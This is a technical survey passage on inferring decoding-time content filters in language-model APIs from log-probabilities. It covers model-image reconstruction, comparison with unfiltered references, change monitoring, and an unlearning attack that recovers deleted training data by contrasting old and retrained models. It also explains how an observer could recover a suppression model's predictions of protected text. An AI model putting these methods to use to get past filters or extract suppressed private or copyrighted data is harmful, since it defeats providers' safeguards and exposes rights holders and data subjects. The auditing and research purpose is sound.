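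The observer's precision depends on the API. When Carlini and colleagues reconstructed logits from log-probabilities and logit bias, their best method was accurate to 23 bits on average. A method for a more restricted API, which returned only the top token's log-probability and allowed only two bias values, was accurate to 6.1 bits. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API could return any of several slightly different distributions for the same request, perhaps because it ran copies of the model on different hardware. An observer who assembles one distribution from several requests has to avoid mixing values from different distributions.

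Finally, the masked token must have been visible in other contexts. If the filter masks A on every prompt, A's log-probability is minus infinity in every output the observer collects, so any row for A fits the data. A row of (1, 1) would give A a logit of 3 here, while a row of (0, −1) would give it a logit of −1. The observer can't recover A's logit without getting its row from elsewhere, such as published weights.

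A permanent block list therefore hides the suppressed probabilities better than a filter that chooses its targets for each prompt. GUARD, for example, would leave its target words' log-probabilities visible on harmless prompts, where an observer can learn how they relate to those of other words.

Even when this works, the result describes only one generation step. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found an approximate version of the same structure across longer sequences. They generated coherent continuations of a prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, and warned that this might get around filters that inspect the prompt. The approximation adds errors of its own, and they did not test the method against filters that change token scores.

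### Offsets on a few tokens

The model image can also reveal a logit offset, even though no token is missing, because the changed scores may no longer match any single hidden state. In the example where the filter lowers A's logit from 3 to 1, the observer sees differences from E of 1 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. The differences for B, C and D all match a hidden state of (2, 1), but that state would give A a difference of 3 instead of 1.

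The observer knows that something is wrong, but not yet that A is the altered token. To find out, the observer can leave out each token in turn and check whether the remaining four are consistent with each other. They are consistent only when A is left out, so if the filter altered just one token, it must have lowered A's logit by 2.

This derivation assumes that the filter changed few scores. If it could have changed any number of them, other explanations are possible. For instance, the hidden state might have been (1, 0), which predicts scores of 1 for A, B and D and 0 for C. The filter would then have raised B and C by 1 each and left A unchanged. An observer who prefers the explanation with the fewest changes is assuming something about how the provider designs filters.

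### Auxiliary models add dimensions

Filters that get their offsets from an auxiliary model usually change every score a little, so looking for a few altered tokens won't work. But an auxiliary model has an output matrix of its own. For the design that Huang and colleagues used, with a tuned and an untuned copy of a small model, the combined logits are

$$\ell' = Wh + \alpha\,(W_{\text{t}}h_{\text{t}} - W_{\text{u}}h_{\text{u}})$$

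where the subscripts stand for the tuned and untuned copies. These logits are a weighted sum of the columns of three matrices, so they can occupy as many dimensions as the three hidden states have numbers between them. With 4,096 numbers in the main model's hidden state and 2,048 in each small one, the maximum is 8,192. If training left the small model's output matrix unchanged, both copies share the same columns and the maximum falls to 6,144. An observer who collects enough outputs and counts more than 4,096 dimensions has found something that the main model could not have produced alone.

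The size of this effect depends on the filter:

- A hard mask adds no dimensions, because the surviving values still come from $W$.
- A constant offset, the same on every prompt, adds at most one dimension.
- Offsets that vary from prompt to prompt but only ever affect 50 particular tokens add at most 50.
- An auxiliary model adds up to the size of its own hidden state, or nothing at all if it uses the main model's output matrix.

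*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives an example of a constant offset, a learned set of logit biases that stays the same at every step. The offset's effect on a token's probability still varies with the preceding text, because the softmax rescales all the probabilities. But it is a fixed vector in logit space, so subtracting one output from another cancels it, and the differences lie within the original $d$ dimensions.

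Counting dimensions can show that a filter added something to the output, but not what it added. To find that out, the observer first needs the main model's image, either from published weights or from prompts on which the filter is inactive. The second approach suits a filter built from an auxiliary pair, because the two copies should nearly agree on unrelated prompts, leaving the filter almost inactive. The observer can then split each filtered output into a piece that lies in the main model's image and a remainder that does not. The remainder must have come from the filter, but the piece inside the image may also contain part of the filter's offset.

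In the five-token example, suppose an auxiliary model affects only A, with a weight of −2. If the observer knows that this model can only move A, the four differences from E determine a unique hidden state, (2, 1), and an original logit of 3 for A. An observer who doesn't know the auxiliary model's image might instead consider a filter that moves A by twice its weight and B and D by its weight. A hidden state of (4, 1) gives logits of 5, 4, 1, 3 and 0 for A through E. With a weight of −2, this second filter turns them into 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the same output the observer saw. If this second filter was used, A's original probability was 0.654 instead of 0.592.

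A full separation therefore requires knowing both images, which may be possible if, for instance, the provider built the filter from a published small model. The images must also not overlap, and enough values must remain to solve for both hidden states at once. For hidden states of size 4,096 and 2,048, that means at least 6,145 values.

### Experiments on counting dimensions

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method for counting dimensions on ordinary models. They collected more outputs than there were numbers in the hidden state and computed the singular values of the collection. Each singular value measures how far the outputs extend in one independent direction. Any values beyond the true number of dimensions should be zero, or close to zero because of rounding errors.

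In initial tests on Pythia models with hidden states of 512 to 1,024 numbers, prompted with single tokens, the singular values always dropped exactly at the size of the hidden state. Carlini and colleagues came within one dimension of the true size for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 dimensions instead of 768 and concluded that the model effectively uses only 757.

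The results for gpt-3.5-turbo were harder to interpret. From nearly 6,000 outputs, Finlayson and colleagues found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two, and that corrupted outputs had inflated the count. About 500 such outputs would account for the difference. An offset filter could also inflate the count, but the experiment gave no evidence of one, and there is a surplus to explain only if the guess about the true size is right. Carlini and colleagues measured two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed their figures, which they withheld at the company's request.

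Finlayson and colleagues also tested how closely an image is tied to a particular model. They took an output from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model at training step 120,000 and tried to write it as a weighted sum of outputs from various checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Only outputs from the same checkpoint gave a close fit, and even the checkpoints just before and after it left large errors. An observer therefore can't rely on the image of an earlier version once the provider has retrained the output matrix.

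This sensitivity could help distinguish a filter from a model update. Finlayson and colleagues interpret a changed image as a sign of fine-tuning, and changed logits within the same image as a sign of either a new hidden prompt or fine-tuning that left the output matrix unchanged. They do not discuss decoding-time filters, but one can infer that retraining the output matrix should cause a mismatch on nearly all prompts, whereas a selective filter should cause one mainly on the prompts that trigger it. A provider that sends sensitive prompts to a different model would produce a similar pattern, but with a much larger mismatch.

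In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to detecting an added part. They wanted to show when somebody had copied a model and disguised it by fine-tuning. They kept the output matrix of Google's Gemma model, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, collected 300 full distributions from each suspect model, and counted the dimensions that lay outside the matrix's image.

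| Suspect model | Dimensions outside Gemma's image |
|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 1 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned in its attention layers | 1 |
| Gemma, output layer fine-tuned on dialogue summaries | 11–12 |
| Gemma, output layer fine-tuned on general instructions | 16–22 |
| Gemma-2, a separately trained model | 300 |

The single dimension for the unchanged model comes from converting probabilities back into logits. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, to an existing weight matrix. Applied to the output layer, LoRA gives logits of $Wh + A(Bh)$. An auxiliary model's offset has much the same form because it adds a small set of columns with weights that depend on the prompt. The result suggests that an observer who knows $W$ could detect a small added part and distinguish it from a different model.

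LoRA's extra term, however, depends on the main model's own hidden state, so the altered model's outputs still occupy only $d$ dimensions, and the change appears only in comparison with the original $W$. An auxiliary model with a separate hidden state would also increase the total number of dimensions. The measured counts also understate the nominal size of the added part. Yang and Wu used thin matrices with 16, 32 and 64 columns, yet the count never exceeded 22. They think training used only some of the available dimensions, and an auxiliary filter could behave the same way.

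None of these experiments used a model behind a decoding-time filter, so their application to filters is derived rather than tested. Extra dimensions also would not prove that a provider was suppressing content, because the provider could have added them to hide the model's true size. Carlini and colleagues propose this as a defence against their own attack. The provider adds extra columns to the output matrix and feeds them random noise, weak enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

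### Offsets that stay inside the image

An auxiliary model that shares the main model's output matrix adds no dimensions. Ji and colleagues built their assistant from the main model's first layers, and if such an assistant also kept the output matrix unchanged, the subtraction would reduce to

$$\ell' = W(h - \alpha h_{\text{assistant}})$$

The filtered probabilities always lie in the main model's image, meaning that some hidden state could have produced them without a filter. An observer would therefore recover a hidden state that fits the probabilities perfectly but is not the one the model computed.

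A further restriction on real models could expose this kind of filter. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the output matrix. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the logits therefore lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse within the image. The paper tests this on four open-weight models, first adjusting each model's outputs to fit the others' images so that they could be told apart only by the ellipse. Each model's outputs were always closest to its own ellipse, by several orders of magnitude.

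In the five-token example, the hidden state (2, 1) has a length of 2.236. Suppose every hidden state must have that length, and the assistant's hidden state is (1, 2), which makes A its top token. Subtracting it at full strength leaves (1, −1), and the logits become 0, 1, −1, 2 and 0. These logits are consistent with one another, but the hidden state recovered from them has a length of 1.414 instead of 2.236. Temperature would also change the length, but by the same factor on every prompt, while a filter's effect would vary.

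This check is practical mainly for people who already have the parameters of the final layers. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs to find the ellipse of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $150,000, not counting the computation to fit it. A wrong length shows only that something changed the output. The observer still wouldn't know A's original probability, because many pairs of hidden states differ by (1, −1).

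## What does comparison with an unfiltered distribution reveal?

An observer who has the unfiltered distribution for the same prompt can read A's original probability directly, without solving for a hidden state. Subtracting one set of log-probabilities from the other then shows what the filter did. The hard part is finding a reference distribution that differs from the filtered one only because of the filter.

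### Where a reference distribution can come from

| Reference | What matches | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probabilities returned beside filtered text | Model, full prompt and computation | Nothing, but the observer must estimate the filtered distribution from drawn tokens |
| Values saved before the provider installed the filter | The user's prompt | Model version, hidden prompt, settings, hardware |
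| An unfiltered endpoint for the same model | The advertised model | Numerical precision, fine-tuning, hidden prompt, settings, hardware |
| The open-weight model, run by the observer | The published weights | The same as for another endpoint |

The first source gives the closest match because the reference and the filtered text come from the same computation. However, it shows the filtered distribution only through sampled tokens, so the observer has to estimate the filtered probabilities. If A is masked and the observer draws 1,000 tokens, the estimate of B's filtered probability should be near 0.534, with a standard error of about 0.016. A server that can return either raw or processed values for each request, as TensorRT-LLM can, would provide values for both distributions, but from two separate computations.

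The observer must have thought to save the values in advance. The saved values cover only the contexts the observer queried at the time, so they can't help with a new prompt or with a continuation that the earlier model never scored.

Another company's endpoint may not run exactly the same model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama endpoints deviated from the reference weights. Running the open-weight model oneself removes that doubt about the reference, but not about the endpoint being tested. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching providers that substitute a cheaper model, is based on the observation that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways. An observer therefore has to compare the endpoint with a family of reference distributions.

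Even two identical requests can give different values, because the order of operations on a chip affects rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on four open-weight models and four kinds of chip, running each prompt 50 times alongside a changing set of other prompts and recording the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The probabilities of very unlikely tokens hardly changed, but their logits varied about as much as those of other tokens, so their log-probabilities are no more reliable than B's.

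These experiments used a single chip at a time, and larger deployments may vary more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that going from two chips to four generally increased the variation in the top token's probability, and that 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the rounding problem. It also found less variation with larger batches, meaning more prompts processed together, whereas Fu and colleagues found more.

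### What one comparison gives

Rearranging the formula for a hard mask gives the suppressed mass as

$$m = 1 - \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

for any surviving token $i$. B rises from 0.218 to 0.534 when the filter masks A, so $m = 1 - 0.218/0.534$, or about 0.592. C, D and E give the same answer, which makes them a check on the assumption of a hard mask. The observer doesn't need to know which token the filter removed, or to have A's value at all.

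For a logit offset, the change in each log-probability is

$$\log\frac{p'_i}{p_i} = \delta_i - \log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$$

*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) uses this formula for watermarks, which shift token scores in a secret pattern so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-written. The second term is the same for all tokens, so subtracting one token's log-ratio from another's removes it and leaves the difference between their offsets.

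| Token | Unfiltered | A masked | Change | A's logit lowered by 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.524 | −∞ | −∞ | −3.653 | −3.129 |
| B | −1.524 | −0.627 | 0.897 | −0.653 | 0.871 |
| C | −2.524 | −1.627 | 0.897 | −1.653 | 0.871 |
| D | −2.524 | −1.627 | 0.897 | −1.653 | 0.871 |
| E | −3.524 | −2.627 | 0.897 | −2.653 | 0.871 |

With the offset, A's log-ratio is about −3.13 and every other token's is 0.87. The difference is −4, the amount that the filter added to A's logit. The observer has to assume that the filter left at least one token's logit unchanged. Raising the logits of B, C, D and E by 4 and leaving A's unchanged would produce the same table.

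One token is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of filter. An observer who saw only B's rise of 0.871 and assumed a hard mask would calculate a suppressed mass of 0.581, even though A was still available to the sampler.

The formulas also apply when the API returns only raw values and the observer must judge from drawn tokens. Each token's log-ratio measures how strongly that draw favours a proposed filter over no filter, and the log-ratios add over independent draws. For a mask on A, this gives the earlier figure of about 7,900 to 1 after ten draws. With the offset of −4, each draw adds 0.767 on average, so ten draws typically favour the offset by about 2,150 to 1. This calculation requires a specific proposed filter, and an observer who tries many filters needs stronger evidence.

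A reference also helps resolve an ambiguity in the earlier truncation example, where top-p sampling at 0.8 and a mask on A left both A and E at zero. Truncation removes the least likely tokens first, so it couldn't have removed A, the most likely token in the reference, while keeping B. Something else must have removed A, but either truncation or the filter could have removed E. The mass formula gives 0.622, the combined probability of A and E. If truncation removed E, the observer can subtract E's known probability of 0.029 to find how much the filter removed.

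If the reference is at temperature 1 and the filtered values are at temperature $T$, the log-probability of each token the filter left unchanged equals its unfiltered value divided by $T$, plus a constant shared by all tokens. In a plot of filtered against unfiltered values, these tokens fall on a straight line with slope $1/T$, and tokens that the filter changed lie off it. An offset applied before temperature is also divided by $T$, so at a temperature of 2 an offset of −4 would appear as −2.

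The precision of the estimate depends on how much the filter removed. A relative error in $p_i/p'_i$ changes the estimate of $m$ by that error times $1-m$. If B's unfiltered probability varies by 2.5 percentage points in either direction, one of the larger fluctuations that Fu and colleagues recorded, the estimated mass ranges from 0.545 to 0.639. Even the lower value would clearly show that the filter removed a large mass. But masking a token with a probability of 0.01 would raise B only from 0.218 to 0.220, and rounding noise could hide the rise completely. Averaging over repeated requests reduces the noise but does not correct a systematic mismatch in the reference.

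### Recovering an auxiliary model's scores

A comparison may reveal more about a filter with an auxiliary model than about a simple block list. In the method that Ji and colleagues developed, and in the one adapted for *CopyShield*, the system subtracts the scores of a model trained on the unwanted documents. With subtraction strength $\alpha$, and leaving out any additional mask, the fall in each token's log-probability is

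$$\log p_i - \log p'_i = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{assistant},i} + \text{constant}$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ and applying the softmax gives the assistant's own next-token distribution.

The offset of −4 in the table comes from the specialist model in the earlier *CopyShield* example. An observer who knows that $\alpha$ is 2 can divide the difference of 4 by 2 and find that the specialist gives A a probability of 0.649 and each other token 0.088. Even without knowing $\alpha$, the observer can recover the specialist's ranking of the tokens.

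In principle, then, an observer who subtracts the log-probabilities gets the predictions of a model trained to reproduce the material the provider wants to suppress. This follows from the algebra, but none of the work discussed here tests it on such a filter. For the pair of models that Huang and colleagues used, the same subtraction would give the ratio of the tuned copy's probabilities to the untuned copy's, which would show what the tuning taught the small model to avoid.

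Comparing the filtered and unfiltered distributions can show which token continues a protected passage, because the filter suppresses that token. Sampling from the unfiltered distribution alone may not show this, since the model often gives several tokens reasonable probabilities and only one of them continues the passage.

### Evidence from unlearning

Experiments on retrained models support the idea that differences carry this kind of information. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019) compared snapshots of language models before and after an update, using two new measures called differential score and differential rank. They found that the comparison could reveal detailed information about how the training data had changed.

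*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, applied a similar comparison to exact unlearning, in which a developer retrains the model without the data it should forget. Researchers usually regard this method as the safest because the retrained model never saw the deleted data. The paper showed that it can make that data less safe if an attacker also has the old model.

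The attack assumes access to the weights or logits of both models, and knowledge of how each deleted passage begins. At every step, it scores the candidate tokens with

$$\log \hat p = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

where $\hat p$ is an estimate of the distribution of the deleted data. The formula comes from treating the old model as a blend of the retrained one and the deleted data:

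$$p_{\text{before}} \propto p_{\text{after}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{deleted}}^{\,\lambda}$$

Solving for the deleted data's distribution gives the scoring formula with $w = 1/\lambda$. With $w = 1$ the attacker gets the old model back, and a larger $w$ exaggerates the difference between the two models.

Suppose a deleted biography says an author came from Lyon. The old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.4, so greedy decoding wrongly picks Paris. The retrained model gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.1. With $w = 2$, each city's score is the square of its old probability divided by its new one, which is 0.42 for Paris and 1.6 for Lyon. The attacker picks Lyon because its probability fell so far after retraining.

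Exaggerating differences can also promote nonsense tokens whose tiny probabilities happened to change. The attack therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the old model was at least a hundred-thousandth of the top token's.

One test used the TOFU dataset and Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the full dataset and another on the 90% that remained after deletion. The attacker knew the questions and tried to recover the answers.

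| Models available to the attacker | ROUGE-L recall | Share of answers extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model only | 0.437 | 0.005 |
| Old model only | 0.566 | 0.070 |
| Both | 0.643 | 0.120 |

ROUGE-L recall is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the output in the right order, and an answer counts as extracted when the recall is 1. Extraction was 7% with the old model alone and rose to 12% when the retrained model was added, even though the retrained model could answer hardly any of the questions by itself. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the retrained model also raised extraction on TOFU from 9.3% to 13.3%. In a test on invented medical records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, extraction rose from 14% to 21%.

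The attack still failed to recover most answers. It helped less when the old model had trained for longer and memorised more, presumably because that model already produced more of the answers without it. The best value of $w$ also depended on the length of training, and the researchers could find it by scoring outputs against the true text, which a real attacker wouldn't have. An attacker who relied on logits saved from an API would also need to have saved them for every context that came up during guided generation.

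The advantage nearly disappeared with approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it. After plain gradient ascent, extraction rose only from 7.0% to 7.3%, and the best result among six approximate methods was 9.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to unlearning that harms the model's general abilities, which changes its probabilities everywhere and obscures the changes connected with the deleted data.

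A decoding-time filter does not damage the main model's weights in this way. If it also leaves unrelated tokens alone, comparing filtered and unfiltered values should show less irrelevant variation than comparing two separately trained models. However, Wu and colleagues did not test filters, and a badly trained auxiliary model could add a lot of irrelevant variation.

Two defences have been tested for retrained models. Adding unrelated training data, up to ten times as much as had been deleted, reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better. At high noise levels, the second model gave the attacker almost no advantage, but the retrained model performed barely better on the remaining data than it had before fine-tuning. Neither defence applies directly to a filter, because both change how the developer trains the model.

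### Using an API's past as the reference

An observer without an unfiltered copy can compare an API's log-probabilities with earlier ones from the same API. Chauvin and colleagues call this approach logprob tracking, and their survey of how many APIs return log-probabilities was part of a study of it.

The method sends the same one-letter prompt, "x", again and again, and records the log-probabilities for the first token of the response. To compare two periods, it does the following:

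1. It builds a list of every token that appeared in any response. If a token is missing from one response, it gets the lowest log-probability in that response.
2. It averages each token's log-probability within each period.
3. It takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these over all tokens. The result is the test statistic.
4. It pools the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the statistic for each split.

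The p-value is the share of random splits that give a statistic at least as large as the observed statistic. This permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the rounding noise, because the random splits contain the same noise.

To find out how small a change the test could detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. With ten responses from each side of a comparison, the test reached an average AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher statistic than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test often detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because it changes the weights much less.

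The best competing method, which compared scores on 100 algebra questions, had an AUC of 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test's advantage in AUC is uncertain. The test is much cheaper, however. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's rates would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then ran it on their 189 live endpoints for more than four months. They flagged a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers could not check the results. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

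In the five-token example, this test would detect a new filter if the API returned processed log-probabilities. Masking A raises the log-probabilities of the other four tokens by 0.897 each. A drops out of the list, so the test assigns it E's value of −2.627, a fall of 2.103. The statistic is then 1.14, above the researchers' threshold of 1.0. If the API returned raw log-probabilities, the statistic would be zero apart from noise.

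The choice of prompt matters more for detecting filters than for detecting the changes the researchers tested. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so tends to alter its predictions on every prompt, including "x". A filter that responds only to questions about a particular novel would leave the prediction after "x" unchanged, so an observer would have to track prompts that trigger it.

### Detecting a change from tokens alone

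In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a version that works without log-probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens are almost tied for first place. At a temperature of zero, small rounding differences make the server return sometimes one of these tokens and sometimes another. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the server returns the same token every time.

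As temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes practically undetectable if one token is clearly ahead, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if the top tokens are exactly tied.

The researchers sent short prompts to 131 endpoints, repeating each prompt three times, and kept those that produced different outputs. They found at least one such border input for 78% of the endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, they collected 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs and later compared them with three new responses to each. On altered versions of nine open-weight models, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, approaching the accuracy of logprob tracking. The next-best method that used only tokens reached 0.61 at that price.

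This test looks at which tokens the server chooses, so it could detect a filter even if the API returned raw log-probabilities, but only if the tie involved a token that the filter affects. If A and B were tied at the top, lowering A's logit by as little as 0.1 should make the server choose B nearly every time, provided that rounding noise is smaller than that.

### Attributing a change to a filter

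Both monitoring methods detect changes of any kind, but neither was designed to tell one cause from another. Providers update models, compress them to lower numerical precision (quantisation), rewrite hidden prompts and move traffic to different hardware. Faults can have similar effects. An infrastructure bug at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to one of its models and went unnoticed for weeks.

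The formulas can help narrow down the cause. The patterns in this table follow from these formulas and from how each change works, except that the entries for updates and hidden prompts are expectations rather than mathematical results.

| Cause | Changes in log-probabilities | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | −∞ for masked tokens, one shared rise for the rest | Those that trigger the filter |
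| Offset on a few tokens | Unusual values for those tokens, one shared value for the rest | Those that trigger the filter |
| Auxiliary-model offset | Different for most tokens | Mainly those related to the unwanted material |
| Truncation | −∞ for the least likely tokens, one shared rise for the rest | All, unless one token dominates |
| Temperature | In proportion to the original log-probability, plus a constant | All |
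| Model update or quantisation | Different for most tokens | Nearly all |
| Hidden prompt | Different for most tokens | Potentially all, especially those its instructions concern |

If a hard mask removes a likely token and raises the log-probabilities of all the others by the same amount, the change is hard to mistake for a model update, because retraining would be very unlikely to shift thousands of tokens equally. According to one user, OpenAI's API omits special tokens. That would produce the same pattern, but knowing which tokens are missing would help to tell the two apart.

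Offsets from an auxiliary model are much harder to attribute. If a provider added a hidden instruction not to quote from a novel, the log-probabilities would shift by varying amounts, mostly on prompts about the novel. A subtraction filter would have much the same effect. The model image may help distinguish the two, because only the filter's auxiliary model can move the logits outside it.

*AgentProv* (2026) found that hidden system prompts added by providers caused text-based tests for model substitution to wrongly flag honest providers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that decoding settings can cause the same error. Someone looking for content filters could conversely mistake a hidden prompt or a substituted model for a filter.

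Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023), in *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models*, came close to testing comparison with an unfiltered distribution for a logit offset. The watermark they studied adds a fixed amount to the logits of a pseudorandom subset of the vocabulary, chosen according to the preceding tokens. Their simplest test asked a model for random numbers from 1 to 100 and compared 1,000 answers with 1,000 from an unmarked copy. It detected many of the watermarks, including some that added only 1 to the chosen logits. But it would also respond to any other change in how the model picked numbers, so it is more easily fooled than a test that looks for one particular pattern.

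They also tested for a pattern specific to the watermark. They averaged the logits over many prompts with the same ending, so that the watermark raised the same tokens each time while other variation tended to cancel out. The averaged logits then separated into two groups, and the distance between the groups was an estimate of how much the watermark added. Routine updates should not create such a gap. This specificity made the test less sensitive, so it worked only when the watermark added at least 5 to the logits, or at least 7 with a less varied set of prompts. A content filter that changes a handful of tokens would produce no large second group, so an observer would need a test designed for that pattern.

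Control prompts offer a more general check. The observer measures log-ratios on prompts that might trigger a filter and on similar ones that shouldn't, such as questions about a copyrighted novel and one in the public domain. As with a mismatch in the model image, a large change confined to the first set points to a selective cause, though not necessarily a filter. The observer should also allow for chance findings, since testing 1,000 unaffected prompts at the 5% significance level would produce about 50 false alarms. *API-TAIL* sets its alarm threshold from many acceptable configurations to allow for legitimate variation, which kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints.

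Outside evidence sometimes shows why an endpoint's outputs changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored border inputs on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which was directly explained by a public changelog. Together AI, a hosting company, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

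## Does returning only the most likely tokens hide the difference?

Most APIs that return log-probabilities return only a few per step. OpenAI returned lists of 20 tokens in the 2025 survey of endpoints, and Google also stops at 20, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. Sneiderman (2026) notes in the blog post *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* that this is about 0.01% of a vocabulary of more than 200,000 tokens. But a filter that changes the text has to act on likely tokens, which are the ones the API returns.

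The length of the list is separate from top-k and top-p sampling, which limit the tokens the server can draw. OpenAI's API seems to return a full-length list regardless of the request's top-p setting. In *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted code to shorten the list to match that setting. A token can therefore be on the list even though the server could never draw it.

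### What a short list still shows

If an API returns two tokens per step in the five-token example, either C or D could be second on a filtered list because they are tied.

| Values returned | First on the list | Second on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | A, −0.524 | B, −1.524 |
| Processed, A masked | B, −0.627 | C, −1.627 |
| Processed, A's logit lowered by 4 | B, −0.653 | C, −1.653 |

With raw values, the short list hides nothing important about A. A token left off a list of the k most likely tokens has a probability of at most 1/(k+1), because at least k other tokens are as likely as it is. A list of 20 therefore includes any token with a probability above 4.8%, and a list of five includes any token above 16.7%. To know that a filter acted, the observer still needs to see that the drawn tokens don't match the returned probabilities.

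With processed values, A is missing, and the observer needs a reference distribution. One token that appears on both lists is then enough to calculate the suppressed mass. B gives 0.592, the same value as with full lists.

The top-20 lists with and without the filter will nearly always have a token in common. A hard mask can't lower the rank of a token it leaves in, so every unmasked token in the unfiltered top 20 is also in the filtered top 20. The lists share nothing only if the filter masks all 20. If it masks three, the other 17 appear on both lists, and each gives the same estimate of the masked probability mass. The three missing tokens must be the masked ones, unless rounding pushed a token in a near-tie for 20th place off the list.

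The observer can't identify masked tokens that were too unlikely to make the unfiltered list, but can work out their total probability. If the filter masks both A and E, B rises to 0.576 and the total probability removed is 0.622. A accounts for 0.592 of that, which leaves about 0.03 for one or more tokens that the observer never saw.

Returning only one token doesn't fully hide the difference. The unfiltered list would contain only A and the filtered list only B, so the observer can't compare two values for the same token. But A would still rank above B if a hard mask had kept it, so the mask must have removed A, and the suppressed mass is at least 0.592.

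A short list hides more when the filter uses a logit offset. If the filter lowers A's logit by 4, A drops off the two-token list, just as it would under a mask. B's probability rises from 0.218 to 0.520, and 1 − 0.218/0.520 is 0.581. If the filter changed only A, this value equals $p_A(1 - e^{\delta_A})$, and solving for the offset gives about −4. A mask would have given 0.592, so the observer has to measure a difference of about 0.01 to tell the two filters apart. A list long enough to include A would show directly which filter was used.

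A list of 20 values is also far too short to reconstruct A from the model image, the low-dimensional space that contains all the model's logits. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, reconstruction requires 4,097 values from the same step. Lists from other steps don't help, because each step has its own hidden state. Even using the fact that the probabilities sum to one, 20 values give at most 20 equations for 4,096 unknowns.

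However, the exact digits of those 20 values can be used to work out the numerical format of a model's logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues do in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Each format can represent only certain numbers, and converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same constant. The method searches for a shift that turns all 20 values back into numbers the format can represent. By this test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16.

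The same test might detect some offset filters without a reference. For example, BF16 can represent 17.25, but if a filter subtracts 2.03 from it in 32-bit arithmetic, the result is 15.22, which BF16 can't represent because its values near 15 are multiples of 0.0625. A token that doesn't fit the pattern of the others would then suggest an offset. A hard mask would leave no such trace, since it shifts all the remaining tokens' log-probabilities equally, and a server could hide an offset by rounding the result back to BF16. This is an inference from the method, which Zhang and colleagues present as a way to identify precision, not filters.

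### Top-p sampling and the order of operations

Truncated sampling affects the returned values only if the API computes them after truncation. In that case, the values also depend on whether the server truncates before or after applying the filter. The table shows both orders for a mask on A and top-p sampling at 0.8.

| Order | Tokens left | Their probabilities | Mass removed, calculated from B |
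|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate, then mask | B | 1 | 0.782 |
| Mask, then truncate | B, C, D | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.622 |

If the server truncates first, it keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.810, and the mask then removes A. If it masks first, B and C sum to only 0.731, so top-p sampling must also keep D.

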